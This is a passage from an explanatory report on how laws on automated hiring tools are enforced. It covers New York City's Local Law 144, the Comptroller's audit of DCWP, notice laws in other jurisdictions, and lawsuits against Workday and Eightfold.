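The federal government has since weakened part of this threat. The four-fifths rule helps identify disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that treats everyone alike still disadvantages one group. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued that enforcing disparate-impact claims contradicts Title VII, the main American law against discrimination at work. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), who used to chair the federal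 agency that enforces Title VII, calls disparate impact a foundational protection that the administration is attacking.

New York employers still have reason to worry about a bad audit. Schwartz & Perry, a law firm that represents workers, points out that New York State has written disparate impact into its own law. Once a worker shows that a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group, the employer must show that the policy is job-related and necessary, and that no less discriminatory alternative exists. A published impact ratio could help the worker show disproportionate harm.

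### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, reported on DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

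According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. DCWP had a formal workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither for these decisions. DCWP has not accepted that employers are breaking the law on a large scale.

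DCWP had taken the 32 companies from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. Reviewing these companies could reveal a badly done audit, but not an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing. DCWP did the reviews poorly, and it had no routine way to look for such employers.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, however, the Comptroller found that the law does allow proactive enforcement but that the agency rarely used this power. DCWP said it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited.

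### Why applicants don't complain

DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in the two years the Comptroller examined, according to Hoodline (2026). This was partly because complaints did not reach the department. When the Comptroller's staff posed as complainants and called 311, the city's general helpline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

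But better call handling would not solve the main problem, which is that applicants are least able to report the worst violation, using a covered tool without telling anyone. DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, any notice they received and an explanation of the suspected violation. Applicants who received no notice usually don't know that a tool assessed them.

The arrangement also penalises partial compliance. An employer that posts a notice but no audit tells every applicant that it uses a covered tool, and anyone who looks for the audit will see that it is missing. If the employer posts neither, complainants have no evidence to work from. A cautious lawyer might reasonably advise a company that has decided not to publish its audit to leave out the notice too.

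Complaints work better where the harm is visible. People know when a restaurant has made them ill, and the Australian researchers who complained about their grant assessments could read them. A rejected job applicant usually gets a short email, which would look the same whether a recruiter spent an hour on the application or software rejected it in a second.

Software vendors know which employers use their tools, but New York City's Local Law 144 puts no duty on vendors. If vendors had to give the city a confidential customer list, inspectors could start with those employers and ask how much weight they give the results. To reduce uncertainty about which employers the law covers, Wright and colleagues suggest extending it to any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. They also want employers to send their audits to one public repository.

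### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff to handle complaints, check whether companies renew their audits each year and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Because of those refusals, employers that publish nothing are about as unlikely to face enforcement as before.

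The agency has since become more aggressive in general. Its commissioner since early 2026 is Samuel Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the agency has more money and staff and a new data analysis division. It advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a city AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. Even so, the city does not appear to have announced a fine under Local Law 144.

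In *Remarks as Prepared*, Levine (2026) also argued that policymakers should "reject the idea that the solution to vast power asymmetries is more disclosure", and praised fixed rules such as the city's minimum pay for delivery workers. The speech was about companies that use personal data to set prices and wages, not about hiring. But the argument also applies to Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish their impact ratios but sets no minimum ratio. Wright and colleagues suggest adding one, though they concede that any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary.

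City legislators have so far focused on complaints and research. A bill from May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP with an online complaint portal. The portal would help people who already know that a tool assessed them. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but adds no enforcement.

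### When later laws tell applicants

Other governments have written notice rules of their own, which differ in when applicants find out and who can act on a violation.

| Law | Starts | When applicants learn about the tool | Explanation of a rejection | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Ten business days before use | None | City agency |
| Ontario, employment standards | January 2026 | In the job advertisement | None | Provincial labour ministry |
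| Illinois, human rights law | January 2026 | At a time set by state rules | None | State agency, and applicants in court |
| California, privacy rules | January 2027 | Before use | On request | Privacy agency and attorney general |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | January 2027 | Before the decision | Yes | Attorney general |
| European Union, AI Act | December 2027 | At no fixed time | On request | National authorities |

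In Ontario, an employer with at least 25 employees that uses AI to screen, assess or select applicants must say so in any public job advertisement. The duty applies however much weight the AI's result carries, so Ontario employers have much less room than New York's to decide that they are exempt. The notice also reaches everyone who reads the advertisement, including people who never apply.

An advertisement that doesn't mention AI is still ambiguous in Ontario, though, because employers that don't use AI need not say so. The province could fix this by requiring every advertisement to state whether AI will assess applicants, as the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* now requires papers to state whether AI was used. Anyone could then see that an advertisement without a statement broke the law, and an employer that used AI secretly would have to publish a false statement.

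Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, and has required them to give notice that they use it. An applicant can file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights and later go to court. The right to sue matters because an understaffed city agency may ignore a case that a lawyer would take. But the applicant still has to know or suspect that AI was involved.

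California has two sets of rules. Civil rights regulations that took effect in October 2025 require employers to keep the data from automated hiring decisions for four years, so the evidence should still exist if a rejected applicant sues. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes growing pressure on employers there. The state privacy agency's rules on automated decisions about hiring, pay and dismissal take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Navigating the New Landscape* (2026). Covered businesses must give notice before they use such a tool and explain on request how it reached its result about a particular person.

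California's privacy rules could have the same problem as New York's. They cover technology that replaces human decisions or comes close to it, so an employer can avoid them by involving a person. California at least requires that person to understand the tool's output, consider it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves every recommendation without reading the applications should not count, but only the employer knows whether recruiters read them.

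Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required employers and software developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI. A state working group unanimously backed a narrower framework in March 2026, and the legislature replaced the law before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, starts in January 2027. It drops the duty of care but still requires notice, an explanation after an unfavourable decision and a chance for human review.

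The explanation is the most useful of these for enforcement. Applicants who learn about a tool before applying have little reason to investigate it, and many will have forgotten it by the time the employer rejects them. Rejected applicants who learn that a tool played a part have a reason to complain and information to include in the complaint. An explanation after the decision also can't change who applies or how they present themselves, the way advance notice did in the hiring experiments.

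Under the new law, employers still decide whether their tool played enough of a part in a decision for the law to apply, and an employer that concealed its use of AI before the decision can conceal it afterwards. Because the law removes the duty of care, an employer that follows the required procedure can comply while using a biased tool. The applicant would need another law to challenge the bias.

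Epstein Becker Green also reports that Connecticut employers will have to give applicants written notice from October 1, 2027.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by purpose and treats those used for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk. A vendor can contest this classification by arguing that its system does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles individuals, as candidate-ranking software generally does. This approach is close to the change Wright and colleagues want in New York. Employers will have to tell applicants when such a system is involved in a decision about them, and rejected applicants will be able to ask for an explanation of its role. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

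European lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2, 2027. EU data protection law already restricts decisions made by software alone and gives people a right to information about how those decisions are made. It also lets individuals sue, which the AI Act does not expressly do. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If courts apply the same reasoning to hiring scores, an employer could not avoid the restriction just by having a recruiter approve the scores.

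### Suing the vendor

Applicants who can't rely on an agency can go to court under older laws. The first American settlement over bias in automated hiring came in 2023, when iTutorGroup, which hired online English teachers, agreed to pay $365,000. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An applicant discovered this by applying twice with the same details except for a later date of birth the second time, and getting an interview only for the second application. Few applicants would think of that test, and it would not reveal a bias that changed the odds by a few percentage points.

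Derek Mobley had only a pattern of rejections to go on when he sued Workday in a federal court in California in 2023, alleging that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Many large companies use Workday's software to receive and sort job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none of them. Some rejections arrived within hours, and one came in the middle of the night. He knew which company to sue because the employers' application pages had sent him to Workday's platform.

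Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the main discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that employers had made Workday their agent by handing it part of the job of rejecting candidates. The humanities grants case left open who is responsible for a biased tool when the employer did not ask for biased results. Lin's ruling addresses that question but does not settle it, because it decided only that the claims could go ahead.

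In May 2025 Judge Lin let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. Workday had told the court that its software had been used to reject about 1.1 billion applications during the period the case covers. In July the judge ordered Workday to identify the customers that had turned on AI features from HiredScore, a company it had bought. That list was for the lawsuit and was not a public register. New York employers don't have to give the city such a list, and DCWP has no equivalent for any vendor.

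In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software scores how well applicants match a job. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants and sells employers reports on them. That would make it a consumer reporting agency, like a company that runs credit or background checks, and subject to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. They do not need to prove that the scores are biased. Eightfold denies collecting data from social media without applicants' knowledge and says it uses data that applicants and employers provide.

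If the claimants are right, employers have been leaving out several disclosures the 1970 law already requires. Before obtaining such a report, an employer must tell the applicant in writing that it may do so and get their permission. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, it must give them a copy and a description of their rights, and the applicant can dispute mistakes. People can sue for between $100 and $1,000 over a wilful violation without showing that it lost them a job. For a vendor that has scored millions of applicants, the total could far exceed New York's fines.

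The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a similar view of hiring scores in 2024 guidance, but withdrew it in 2025. Courts will have to decide without that guidance whether the old definition covers software that ranks applicants. In October 2026, Mills described the legal theories in both lawsuits as still being tested, including, in the Workday case, whether vendors can face discrimination claims under state law. Workday has had to disclose customers to the claimants, but the Eightfold case does not yet appear to have forced the release of any applicant's score.
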